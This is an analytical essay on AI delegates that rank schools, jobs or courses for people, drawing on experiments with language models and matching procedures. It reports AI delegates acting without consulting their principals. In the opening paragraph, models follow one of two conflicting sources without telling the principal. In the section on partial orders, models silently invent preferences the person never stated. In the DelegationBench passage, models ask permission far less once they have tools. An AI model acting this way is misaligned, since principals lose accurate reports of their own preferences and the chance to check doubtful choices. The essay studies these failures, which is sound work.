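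When the stakes are that high, it makes sense to collect both instructions and choices, partly to see where they disagree. In the lottery experiment, the two agents built on Claude made different predictions about a quarter of the time. When the two conflict, a delegate that has both could follow one without telling the principal, as Claude and GPT-5.4 did at different rates. It would do better to ask the principal, since at least one of them must be wrong.

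## Turning a short description into a full ranking

Once a delegate has the principal's instructions and answers, it must turn them into a ranking. In pointwise ranking, the model scores each option, and the scores determine the order. In pairwise ranking, it chooses which of two options the person would prefer, and repeats this until it has compared enough pairs to order the list. In listwise ranking, it receives all the options at once and writes them out in order. For 50 options, the number of calls to the model can range from one with listwise ranking to more than 2,000 with pairwise ranking.

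| Method | Calls for 50 options | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one option per call | 50 | Many equal scores; standards that drift between calls |
| Pairwise, every pair | 1,225, or 2,450 with each pair shown both ways round | Circular preferences |
| Pairwise, using merge sort (a standard sorting method) | At most 237 | One wrong answer can misplace options the model never compared |
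| Listwise | 1 | Missing or repeated options |

If a model gives 14 options the same score of 0.8, it leaves 91 pairs unordered. Pairwise ranking makes the model choose between the options in each pair, but its choices may be inconsistent. For example, it might rank North above South, South above West and West above North. No list can match all three choices, so the usual fix is to count how many comparisons each option wins. These cycles also show where the model's judgments are uncertain. Pointwise scores can't form cycles, so a list based on them looks consistent even where the scores were guesses.

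*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) compares a scoring method with a tournament on flight bookings, shopping and exam timetables. The scoring method applies a formula to the options' measured features, while in the tournament the model picks winners from small batches. Scoring did very well when the person's preferences suited the formula, but the tournament was more robust. A formula that adds up points for price and travel time, for instance, suits someone who trades one against the other, but not someone who refuses any flight before eight in the morning. Tournaments also need few model calls, only six for 50 options in batches of ten. However, they produce only a winner, and a matching procedure needs the full order.

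A delegate can combine the methods by scoring every option and then comparing only the top scorers in pairs. In simulations by Rusak and colleagues, most matches came from the top 15 ranks, which make only 105 pairs.

### What people did with 50 tasks

Rusak and colleagues tested whether a model can rank options for real people from a short description. They recruited 781 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each worker wrote a paragraph of guidance for a friend who would be picking Prolific tasks for them, including anything to avoid. The workers could earn a bonus if this description fitted their later ranking of 50 realistic tasks, such as a 35-minute map exercise for $7.50 or a 20-minute survey about digital tools for $4.

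The tasks appeared in random order, so the researchers could measure how much sorting each person had done. They counted the fewest moves that would turn the starting order into the final one. For example, turning A, B, C, D, E into B, C, D, E, A takes one move, because only A has to go to the end. Fully sorting a random list of 50 takes 39 moves on average, and none of 1,000 simulated lists took fewer than 34. The participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order, and roughly 90% of participants were below 34. Participants made about 24 moves each, so a typical participant could not have fully sorted the list even if every move had been necessary.

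Most people moved their favourite tasks to the top one after another. Some also moved a few tasks they disliked to the bottom, but they moved few tasks into ranks 20 to 45.

Low stakes don't fully explain this. On an MBA course that one of the researchers taught, teams of students used the same screen to rank 31 companies, one of which they would work with for the whole semester. They had days to think about it, and many still under-sorted, though less severely. Deferred acceptance then assigned the teams to companies. (The companies didn't rank the students themselves. A language model scored the students for them from written profiles, so one side of this real market already depended on delegates.)

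Some people may have left tasks alone because they had no preference between them. Of the 50 tasks that Rusak and colleagues list, 39 were either 20-minute tasks for $4 or 15-minute tasks for $3.50. Two of the tasks, a "Moral Dilemma Task" and an "Ethical Dilemma Task", had the same length and pay and very similar descriptions. The benchmark of 39 moves is based on everyone having a definite order for all 50 tasks, so it probably overstates how much people left out. The experiment shows convincingly that the lists were incomplete, but not whether the cause was fatigue or indifference. This matters because a delegate can help people who are tired of ranking, but can't recover preferences they don't have.

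### From a paragraph to 50 numbers

The descriptions varied in how much of the ranking they determined. One participant disliked any study longer than ten minutes, which counted against 43 of the 50 tasks. Another wanted tasks under 25 minutes and was open to almost any topic. That limit ruled out only four tasks, so the model had to order the other 46 from weaker hints, such as a liking for multiple-choice questions. A third participant's firmest request was to avoid anything about animals, but none of the 50 tasks involved animals.

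Rusak and colleagues see short descriptions of a person's preferences as a strength because they still apply when new tasks appear. In their example, a travelling nurse is choosing among thousands of short hospital contracts. The nurse could describe the kind of hospital, shifts and housing they prefer once, and a model could score each new contract without asking again.

To turn a description into numbers, the researchers first fixed the two ends of a scale. The task at the top of the participant's own list got a utility of 1. A language model then picked the task that fitted the description worst, and that task got 0. For each of the other 48, the model answered a question that comes from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The person can either do this task for certain or enter a lottery that gives them their favourite task with probability *p* and their least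 favourite otherwise. The value of *p* that makes the two equally attractive is the task's utility:

*u*(task) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Suppose a participant wanted short tasks, disliked political ones and enjoyed giving feedback to businesses. Their favourite was a five-minute game, and the model chose a 20-minute political survey as the worst task. The model then scores a 15-minute product test, which involves feedback for a business but is a bit long, by comparing it with a lottery between the game and the survey. The person would probably take the lottery if it offered a 90% chance of the game, but at 30% they would rather have the product test for certain. If the two are equally attractive at 65%, the product test gets a utility of 0.65. A 20-minute app test might get 0.5, which would place it below the product test. Sorting the tasks by utility gives the full ranking.

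In practice, the researchers explained the lottery in the prompt, listed a batch of tasks and asked only for the utilities, rather than having the model work through a series of lotteries for each task. They used batches because the model sometimes returned the wrong number of utilities when given too many tasks. They describe batches of six, but the prompt they print has eight tasks. Since 48 tasks make six batches of eight, they may have mixed up the two figures. A full list took seven or nine calls, depending on the batch size, including the call to find the worst task. Every batch had the same best and worst tasks as reference points, which should have kept the scale consistent.

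The method gives a cardinal utility for every task, but nobody tested those numbers directly. Participants were never shown the lotteries, so it is unclear whether 0.65 measures how strongly someone feels or is only a plausible number between 0.5 and 0.8. The prompt also contained sample answers, such as three similar tasks at 0.83, 0.81 and 0.78, which may have influenced the spacing between utilities.

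### Agreement with the human lists

Rusak and colleagues compared the model's rankings with the participants' own using the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. They excluded each person's favourite task because the model had been told it, leaving 49 tasks and 1,176 pairs. The model's rankings were clearly closer to the participants' than random ones were, though the researchers show only the spread of distances and give no average.

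The model's rankings were closer to those of people who had sorted more. The correlation between the number of moves and the Kendall distance was −0.38, so the number of moves accounts for about 14% of the variation in distance. The correlation for time spent ranking was similar, at −0.36. Rusak and colleagues conclude that the comparison probably understates how well the model did, because the human lists were incomplete, and they are probably right to some extent.

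But people who sort carefully may write more careful descriptions, and people with strong tastes have more to sort and more to write about. Either would produce the same correlation, even if the model did no better than chance on the pairs people left unsorted.

### A market that uses strength of preference

Random serial dictatorship needs only a ranking, but Rusak and colleagues used the model's utilities in a different procedure, which Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979. It treats each option as a set of probability shares that people buy with equal budgets of artificial money (*Time-Efficient Algorithms for Nash-Bargaining-Based Matching Market Models*, 2021). A share of 0.3 in a task is a 30% chance of getting it, and each person's shares must add up to one. Each person gets the mix of shares with the highest expected utility that they can afford, at prices that make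 demand equal supply. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist (Vazirani and Yannakakis, *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, 2020). A random draw then turns the shares into an assignment.

Suppose three workers, Dev, Elif and Finn, want the same three tasks and rank them in the same order.

| | Game | Product test | Political survey |
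|---|---|---|---|
| Dev's utility | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Elif's utility | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Finn's utility | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under random serial dictatorship, each worker has a one-in-three chance of each task. Their expected utilities are 0.4 for Dev, 0.4 for Elif and 0.6 for Finn. All three lists are identical, so the procedure can't take into account that Finn would be almost as happy with the product test.

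In the Hylland-Zeckhauser market, each worker has a dollar to spend. The market balances if the game costs $2, the product test costs $1 and the survey is free. Finn buys the product test and gets a utility of 0.8. Dev and Elif each buy a 50% chance of the game and get the survey otherwise, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. All three are better off than under random serial dictatorship.

This depends on the utilities being right. Suppose Dev's delegate gets the order right but gives the product test a utility of 0.8. Dev's reported utilities now match Finn's, and the prices become about $1.67 for the game and $1.33 for the product test. Elif gets a 60% chance of the game. If Dev and Finn receive equal shares, each has a 20% chance of the game, 50% of the product test and 30% of the survey. Dev's true expected utility is then 0.3, which is lower than under random serial dictatorship.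 The delegate's ranking has a Kendall distance of zero from Dev's own, so a test based only on the order would not detect the error.

The procedure is also Pareto optimal, meaning no one can do better without someone else doing worse, and in large markets a person has little to gain by misreporting their utilities. Neither property protects someone whose delegate has misjudged their utilities, because both take the reported utilities as given. The prices can also be hard to find in large markets, and *Settling the Complexity of Hylland--Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) studies how hard.

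### Which match people chose

To see whether the utilities were useful, Rusak and colleagues simulated two markets for every participant: a crowded one with the 49 people whose lists were most similar to the participant's, and an uncrowded one with the 49 whose lists were most different. In each market, they ran random serial dictatorship on the human lists and Hylland-Zeckhauser on the model's utilities.

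They also ran a job application game in which each person applied for one task. If several people applied for the same task, a random draw decided who got it, and the others got nothing. Only 23% of participants applied for their top-ranked task, though 70% chose one from their top ten, so many seem to have taken the competition into account.

Random serial dictatorship gave most people their first choice in the uncrowded markets, where Hylland-Zeckhauser did slightly worse. In the crowded markets, Hylland-Zeckhauser gave more people an option near the top of their lists, according to both the model's rankings and the participants' own.

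Two days after the ranking exercise, 704 of the 781 participants came back. Each saw the tasks that the three procedures had assigned them in either the crowded or the uncrowded market and picked their favorite, without knowing which procedure had produced which task. In the uncrowded market, about 45% picked the task from the application game, about 35% picked the one from random serial dictatorship, and the fewest picked the one from Hylland-Zeckhauser. In the crowded market, the application game's share was lower, at around 30%, and Hylland-Zeckhauser's was higher, but random serial dictatorship was the most popular.

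The abstract reports that "participants themselves prefer LLM-generated matches over simpler alternatives under high congestion". But one of those alternatives, random serial dictatorship, produced its matches from lists that people had sorted themselves, even if incompletely. The introduction says more accurately that people in crowded markets moved towards either of the two procedures. The follow-up shows that the model's matches became relatively more attractive when competition increased.

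Even that may partly reflect how the application game works. If the game left a participant without a task, they could choose only from the other two procedures' tasks. This should happen more often in crowded markets, and it would raise both procedures' shares without improving their matches. Rusak and colleagues say that only a small fraction of participants had fewer than three tasks to choose from, so this is unlikely to explain the whole change.

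The half-sorted lists did well, which is unsurprising because people had put most of their effort into the top of the list, where most matches come from. In the follow-up, 67% of participants in the crowded condition had at least one task from their own top ten to choose from, and 26% had their first choice. The researchers acknowledge that this left little opportunity to test whether the model could order the middle of the list better than people had.

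### What the comparison leaves open

The prompt gave the model both the description and the person's first choice, which came from the ranking that the description was supposed to replace. Leaving that task out of the Kendall distance doesn't fully remove the advantage, because the prompt included the task's details and the model could give similar tasks higher scores. In the simulated markets, the model's utilities also had the correct first choice built in. This is no objection to the method in practice, since a real delegate can easily ask for a first choice, but the experiment didn't test whether a one-paragraph description is enough by itself.

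The experiment also changed the procedure and the source of the preferences at the same time. Someone may have preferred the Hylland-Zeckhauser task because the model predicted their preferences well or because the procedure handles competition better. If they preferred the task from random serial dictatorship, their own list may have been more accurate, or they may have drawn an early turn. Running random serial dictatorship on the model's rankings would have helped separate these explanations, and the researchers already had the data for it. Running Hylland-Zeckhauser on the participants' own lists would have been harder, because it needs utilities and the participants had given only an order.

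Rusak and colleagues report that Hylland-Zeckhauser increased overall welfare in crowded markets, but they measured welfare with the same utilities they had used to make the assignments, so the measure couldn't detect errors in those utilities. In the example above, the three workers' total expected utility is 1.8 when the market uses correct numbers. When Dev's delegate gets the product test wrong, the true total falls to 1.5, but the total calculated with the delegate's numbers is still 1.8, because Dev appears to have 0.6 instead of 0.3.

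The researchers recognise the risk of circularity and reply that the model agreed well with people's top choices. This is weak reassurance, since the model had been given each person's first choice. Better evidence is that Hylland-Zeckhauser also did well on the participants' own rankings. But those rankings can't be used to check whether the model judged the strength of people's preferences correctly. And when people chose for themselves, they still picked the task from random serial dictatorship most often.

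The experiment indicates that a short description and a first choice are enough for a model to rank options much better than chance, and that some people prefer the resulting match to one based on their own list. It doesn't show that the model's list is better than one people have sorted themselves, at least near the top. Models newer than those in the April 2025 study may well score the tasks more accurately, but using a better model wouldn't separate the effect of the list from that of the procedure.

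### Lists of 10 to 100 options

The same researchers have since run a version with lists of different lengths. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a Strange Loop Canon essay on AI agents in markets, describes an experiment in which people wrote a few paragraphs about what they wanted in a job and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the lists grew, the effort people put into ranking levelled off and the quality of their choices became less stable. Rankings from the descriptions held up better, and their advantage was larger in crowded markets. The study is probably *Taste-as-Program*, which *Benjamin Manning Resume* lists as Manning's work in progress with Rusak and Horton.

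Varying the list's length improves on the original experiment, which showed that people don't finish sorting 50 tasks but couldn't show at what length a delegate starts to do better than they do. The essay gives no figures, so it doesn't establish that length either. It also doesn't mention whether the new experiment tests the human and AI lists under the same procedure.

Strange Loop Canon also reports a simulation that avoids the problem of incomplete human lists by giving simulated customers known preferences, set as weights on six qualities of a service provider. The customers described what they wanted in free text, and either a language model or a set of fixed rules estimated the weights from their descriptions. Matches improved mainly because the model extracted more from the text than the rules did. Follow-up questions added less than expected.

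## Filling in preferences the principal never stated

Suppose a student tells a delegate that they prefer nursing to pharmacy and history to law. These four options make six pairs, and the student has ranked only two of them, leaving open, for example, whether they prefer nursing to history. Mathematicians call an incomplete ranking like this a partial order. Six complete rankings agree with it, and the delegate has to submit one of them.

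Now the student adds that they prefer pharmacy to dentistry. If their preferences are consistent, they must also prefer nursing to dentistry, so the delegate can infer that pair. The five programmes make ten pairs. The student has ranked three, a fourth follows from those, and six are undetermined. If the delegate submits nursing, history, pharmacy, dentistry, law, the list ranks all ten pairs without showing that the delegate chose the order of six.

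On a long list, the pairs whose order the delegate invents can outnumber the pairs the person has settled. A student who ranks ten favourites, and prefers them all to the other 102 programmes on offer, has settled 1,065 pairs. Ranking those 102 programmes against each other would settle another 5,151 pairs, which is 83% of the total.

Some of those pairs are easy to guess. Someone who has mentioned three health courses probably prefers dentistry to law, though nothing they said implies it. The harm from filling gaps depends on whether the delegate distinguishes its guesses from stated preferences, how often it guesses right, and what else it could have done.

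### Noticing that an order is missing

*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) found that language models with advanced reasoning generally understood complete rankings, although small errors added up in long procedures. Incomplete rankings cause much more trouble. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on matching questions about the same preferences. Some questions had an answer that followed from the information, while for others the right response was to say that the answer was unknown.

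In one task that closely resembles a delegate's job, models saw an incomplete list of preferences and were asked to rank four items, two of which weren't on the list. The correct response was to rank only the two listed items. Although the prompt included the words "if known", GPT-5.2, Claude and GPT-OSS never did this, whether the list covered 50, 100 or 200 items. Gemini did it at most 20% of the time.

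This scoring is a little harsh, because if someone lists their favourites in order and stops, it is reasonable to assume that they like the missing items less. But the models also chose which of the two missing items came third and which fourth, and that assumption gives no basis for the choice. When Gemini answered simpler questions about missing items, it sometimes added them to the end of the list in the order of their labels, or assumed that the user had made a typing error.

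The models made opposite errors on partial orders. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang gave them up to 150 stated comparisons among 100 items and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. To answer, a model has to look for a chain of comparisons linking the two items, as pharmacy linked nursing to dentistry above. The table shows the share of correct answers with 150 comparisons, for pairs linked by a chain of length nine and for pairs with no link.

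| | Linked pairs | Linked pairs, with a "not enough information" option | Unlinked pairs | Unlinked pairs, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Without the extra option, Claude invented an order for every unlinked pair, usually by comparing how many other items each had beaten or lost to. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS stopped searching too early and declared linked items incomparable. Their high scores on unlinked pairs are therefore less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "can't tell" would score 100% on those pairs and 0% on linked pairs.

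Offering the option had mixed effects. Averaged across the two kinds of pair, Gemini's score rose from 75% to 100% and Claude's from 50% to 67%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 57% to 55% and GPT-OSS's from 62% to 55%. Claude stopped inventing orders but also failed to answer two thirds of the questions it had previously got right. That is an improvement for a delegate that can ask its principal, since an unnecessary question takes a few seconds, but it would make a delegate that drops any option it can't place less useful.

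Few applicants would state 150 comparisons. Given 50, all four models got every linked pair right. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS also recognised every unlinked pair, but Gemini recognised 80% and Claude only 13%. So when a delegate has few stated comparisons, the main danger is that it will make up an order, and the risk varies greatly between models. Newer models may do better.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tried worked examples and explicit instructions not to make assumptions, but neither reliably stopped the models from filling in missing preferences. When an answer existed, letting the models write and run code removed their errors on long lists. But in the four-item task, every program still ranked all four items, because the models had written their assumptions into the code.

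### How good the guesses are

Unnoticed guesses about a person's preferences would matter less if they were usually right. Researchers have tested the accuracy of such guesses with digital twins, models that receive one person's survey answers and then answer new questions as that person. The useful baseline is the answer the same model would give for anyone.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited back people from Toubia and colleagues' dataset and ran 19 new studies with them. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 83%. The correlation shows whether the twins capture differences between people on the same question.

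| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over having no information about the person, and their gain over the 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. About 88% of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge, which may also explain much of the improvement over random guessing that Toubia and colleagues found. Replacing GPT-4.1, the main model in the new studies, with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help.

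These measures don't directly show how well a twin ranks options. A twin that rates every option one point too high still puts them in the right order, so its accuracy score can understate how well it ranks. Agreement with one person's ranking can overstate how well the twin knows that person, because giving everyone the same popular order gets many pairs right for most people. The low correlation shows that the twins picked up little of what set people apart, so their rankings may have this second problem.

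Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results with data from a long-running German household survey. They built twins of 500 people with three open-weight models and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the twins' information, so some of the missing answers were probably closely related to known ones. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on entirely new studies. A delegate that has seen someone rank 50 survey tasks and has to place a 51st is closer to the German case, while one that has to rank degrees after a chat about hobbies is closer to Peng and colleagues' case.

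The German twins improved as they received more answers, though the gains tapered off. With all the available information, they were also more accurate when given a person's original answers than when given a written summary. A delegate that keeps only its own summary of a conversation may therefore discard information it could use to fill gaps.

Studies of voting are closer to ranking because people choose between options. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports an experiment in which Brazilians chose between random pairs of policies, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that people always pick the policies of the candidate on their own political side. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result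 shows that even fairly weak ones could learn something about individuals beyond their party.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had models fill in whole ballots from voters' demographics, politics and attitudes. In US presidential elections with two options, the models matched individual voters 84.5% of the time. In the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents distributed a public budget among many local projects, the match, measured on pairs of options, was 5.7% for the real vote and 28% for a survey held beforehand. Political leanings help a lot in predicting a vote between two parties, but little in predicting whether someone wants a new playground or a concert. The models are old, and an ordinary statistical learning model did slightly better. Still, a list of 112 degree programmes is more like the Aarau ballot than like a presidential election.

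In both voting studies, the models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted, since errors about different people partly cancel out. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes delegates for people who miss some votes in a series, and these delegates could benefit from the same effect. The effect doesn't protect individuals in a matching market. If a delegate wrongly ranks West above South for Ana and makes the opposite mistake for Chloe, the errors cancel out on average, but both students may end up at the wrong school.

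### Less variety than real people have

Filled-in preferences also tend to be too similar from person to person. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes Peng and colleagues studied. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.

Models can misjudge people's tastes when they infer them from demographics. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 seven demographic facts about each of 9,249 Americans and asked which of 17 music genres the person liked. People liked 24% of the genres on average, and the models overestimated this by 16 to 22 percentage points. About 19% of people liked folk music, but GPT-4.1 predicted that 82% did. The models also exaggerated group differences. Women were somewhat more likely than men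 to enjoy Broadway musicals, and the gap was several times larger in the models' predictions.

The associations between genres in the models' answers bore almost no relation to those among real people, with a correlation of 0.06 across all pairs of genres. Among real people, liking blues and liking classic rock were fairly strongly associated. In the models' answers that link almost vanished, while a strong one appeared between hip-hop and bluegrass. This test was harder than a delegate's usual task, because the models didn't know any genre the person liked. A model that knows someone loves blues might well guess that they like classic rock. The study is therefore better evidence against filling gaps from demographics alone, as a delegate does when it has only a form with a name, an age and an address, than against filling them from known tastes.

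Aiming for accuracy makes this loss of variety hard to avoid. Suppose 60% of applicants who resemble Ana prefer South to West. A delegate that puts South first for all of them will be right 60% of the time. One that chooses at random, with a 60% chance of South, will be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Each applicant is better off with the more likely order, but then they all get the same order, and the 40% who prefer West get a list that looks just as certain as everyone else's.

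Statisticians who fill in missing survey answers use multiple imputation to keep track of the uncertainty this adds. They complete the dataset several times with different plausible values and check how much the results vary. A delegate could similarly draw up several complete rankings that all agree with what the principal said. If two options change order from one ranking to the next, the delegate is guessing about that pair.

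This only works if the model is unsure when it should be. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, filled in more than 5 million survey answers and checked whether the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When answers were missing at random from American surveys, a standard statistical method's intervals contained it 96% of the time, compared with 64% and 76% for two language models given no examples. Giving the better model 100 answers from similar respondents raised its figure to 91%. They also found that a method's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it handled uncertainty. A delegate's lists could therefore agree with one another too often, and it would fail to recognize some of its guesses as guesses.

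### Guess, tie, shorten or ask

A delegate that does notice a gap can fill it with a fixed rule instead of a model's guess. One example is Habermolt, an online platform where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *Habermolt* that the platform's voting method needs a complete ranking of the proposed statements from every agent. When someone adds a statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agent next reviews it. The rule treats every new statement the same way, but it still invents preferences. Adding a statement to a ranking of ten places it above or below each of the ten, though the user has expressed none of those preferences. In a school market, the same rule would put a new school above half of Ana's options before she had heard of it.

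A delegate that declares a tie for an undetermined pair reports that the principal is indifferent when the delegate simply doesn't know, even though a tie seems more honest. The principal can lose a preferred place as a result. Suppose the three students from the first section are assigned by random serial dictatorship, with Ben choosing first, then Ana, then Chloe. Ben takes North. Ana's delegate has declared a tie between South and West, and Chloe prefers South. A procedure that uses ties to help others would give Ana West and Chloe South. If Ana really were indifferent, this would help Chloe without hurting Ana. But if Ana values South at 0.9 and West at 0.2, as in the earlier example, she loses 0.7.

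Many procedures need a strict order and would have to break the tie anyway. Once it is broken, deferred acceptance can still find an assignment that is weakly stable, meaning that no student and school would both strictly prefer each other to what they got. Sometimes no assignment meets the stricter definitions of stability that take ties into account. For the principal, a random tie-break gives the same result as a delegate's coin toss, but the district would at least know that the order was arbitrary.

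Delegates may also drop ties that the principal did state, for example by favoring one of two schools that the principal called equally good. When Hosseini, Khanna and Wang asked models for a person's top choices and the cut-off fell inside a tie, Gemini broke the tie every time, GPT-OSS 90% of the time, Claude half the time and GPT-5.2 40%.

Leaving out the uncertain options is usually the worst choice. Assignment procedures normally treat an unlisted option as unacceptable, so they will leave someone without a place rather than assign it. Suppose Ana can't get into North but could get into either South or West, and having no place is worth 0. If her delegate lists both in an order chosen by coin toss, she gets 0.55 on average. If it lists only North because it can't order the other two, she gets 0. Listing just one of the two at random also gives her 0.55 on average when both are open,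 but if only one is open, she has a 50% chance of getting no place. When the procedure is strategyproof and the list can be as long as she likes, leaving out an acceptable school can't help her.

A shorter list is right when the principal would rather have no place than a particular option. Models seem to err by including too many options. In the allocation tasks run by Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, when the models couldn't give everyone something from their list, they consistently handed out unlisted items instead of leaving people with nothing. The models in the music study also approved far too many genres. A delegate should therefore ask which options the principal would refuse, which takes much less effort than ranking them. With 112 programmes, there are at most 112 such questions, but thousands of pairs to compare, and a single answer such as "nothing outside the province" can settle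 dozens of the questions.

Asking is the only one of the four choices that brings in new information about the principal. Habermolt gives some indication that asking helps. Its agents can join a discussion on their own if they judge that they know enough about the user, or the user can start an interview on the topic first. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who take the time for one may have more distinctive views. The evidence is therefore suggestive at best, but it casts doubt on the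 agents' judgement that they knew enough.

Agents also ask less often once they can act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios about tasks such as deleting files, moving meetings and making purchases. In one setting, the model saw a proposed action and chose whether to go ahead, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In the other, it received the same scenario as a task, with tools for carrying it out and for asking the user. Every model asked less often when it had the tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases without tools and 4.2% with them, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 40% and 6.7%.

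The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. Also, most of the scenarios were about permission, and only a few involved missing information. But the result is a reason not to trust a delegate just because it says, when asked, that it would check with its principal about a doubtful pair. When it has a form to fill in and submit, it may do so without checking.

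Explicit rules worked much better. When a written policy specified exactly when to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right decision at least 97% of the time. A delegate could have a rule to ask whenever two programmes within reach have no settled order. But the model would have to recognise such pairs, which the models in the earlier tests failed to do. The developer could leave that step to ordinary software, which can store the principal's stated comparisons and search for a chain of them linking any two options, without making assumptions. The model would still have to turn the principal's words into comparisons correctly, but the software would then find every pair whose order they left open.

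With thousands of open pairs, the delegate also has to choose which ones to ask about. The student who prefers nursing to pharmacy and history to law has four open pairs. Asking whether they prefer nursing or history settles two of them, whatever the answer. Asking whether they prefer pharmacy or history settles all four if they choose pharmacy, but only one if they choose history. If the six possible rankings are equally likely, the student will prefer history to pharmacy five times out of six, so the delegate should ask about nursing and history first.

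## Ranking bundles instead of single items

In the lists discussed so far, a person gets only one school, job or degree programme. A student choosing a term's courses needs several at once, so the ranking that matters is of whole schedules. Choosing five courses from 25 gives 53,130 possible schedules, with about 1.4 billion pairs to compare. Nobody can rank that many, so the student has to provide something much shorter, and a delegate or a formula has to produce the ranking from it.

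The simplest formula scores each course and adds up the scores. This works if a course's value doesn't depend on the rest of the schedule, but it often does. As *Fair Allocation with Dichotomous Preferences over Item Complements* (2026) explains, some courses are substitutes, meaning one could replace another, while others are complements, which a student wants together.

Suppose Gita has to choose two of four courses. Taken alone, Negotiation is worth 90 to her, Bargaining 80, Statistics 60 and Forecasting 30. Negotiation and Bargaining teach the same material, so Bargaining adds nothing if she also takes Negotiation. Forecasting is hard to follow without Statistics, but the two together would qualify her for a job she wants, which makes the pair worth 160.

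| Schedule | Sum of the scores | Value to Gita |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and Bargaining | 170 | 90 |
| Negotiation and Statistics | 150 | 150 |
| Bargaining and Statistics | 140 | 140 |
| Negotiation and Forecasting | 120 | 120 |
| Bargaining and Forecasting | 110 | 110 |
| Statistics and Forecasting | 90 | 160 |

All four scores are correct, but adding them ranks her worst schedule first and her best one last. It puts nine of the 15 pairs of schedules in the wrong order, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. Subtracting 80 from schedules that combine Negotiation with Bargaining and adding 70 to those that combine Statistics with Forecasting would fix the ranking. With 25 courses there are 300 possible corrections, one for each pair of courses, so the student or the delegate has to know which ones matter.

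### What Wharton's students could report

Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested how well people rank bundles without a delegate. In 2011, they asked 132 MBA students at the Wharton School to choose five courses from 25 real courses offered the following term. Students scored the courses they wanted from 1 to 100 and could add a bonus or penalty for any pair. They had ten minutes, and could view the ten schedules that scored highest based on what they had entered so far.

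The scores went into a procedure similar to Hylland-Zeckhauser, except that students spent their artificial money on seats instead of on chances of getting a single item. Each student received the highest-ranked schedule they could afford.

Afterwards, the students picked the schedule they preferred from each of up to 19 pairs. Their choices matched the ranking from their scores 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when they strongly preferred one schedule. Three quarters of the students contradicted their own scores at least once, but most contradictions were small, with a typical gap between the two schedules of 38 points, about a third of the value of a favourite course.

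Some of these contradictions probably came from the choices, not the scores. Budish and Kessler asked one question twice, at the beginning and end of the comparisons, with the two schedules swapped on the screen. Of the 115 students who answered it, 17 (15%) switched schedules, which is close to the 16% of comparisons in which choices contradicted scores. The repeated question may have been harder than most, since it compared two schedules the student had tried to get, and students couldn't say that they liked both equally.

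Students had the most trouble expressing how strongly they preferred some courses to others. Suppose a student ranks ten courses from first to tenth. The ranking alone shows that a schedule with courses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is better than one with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, because each course in the first schedule ranks above its counterpart in the second. But choosing between courses 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 and courses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 depends on how much better the top two are. Scores were 21 percentage points more likely to contradict a student's choice in comparisons like the second one. A delegate that misjudges strength of preference can still submit a perfect ranking when people receive one item each, but the same mistake can put schedules in the wrong order when they receive bundles.

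The median student entered no bonuses or penalties. Perhaps few courses affected one another's value, or perhaps students spent their ten minutes on the scores. Wharton staff also thought that some students wanted at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, which bonuses for pairs of courses can't fully capture. When the scores ranked such a balanced schedule below an unbalanced one, they were about 15 percentage points more likely to contradict the student's choice, though this estimate rests on only 15 contradictions.

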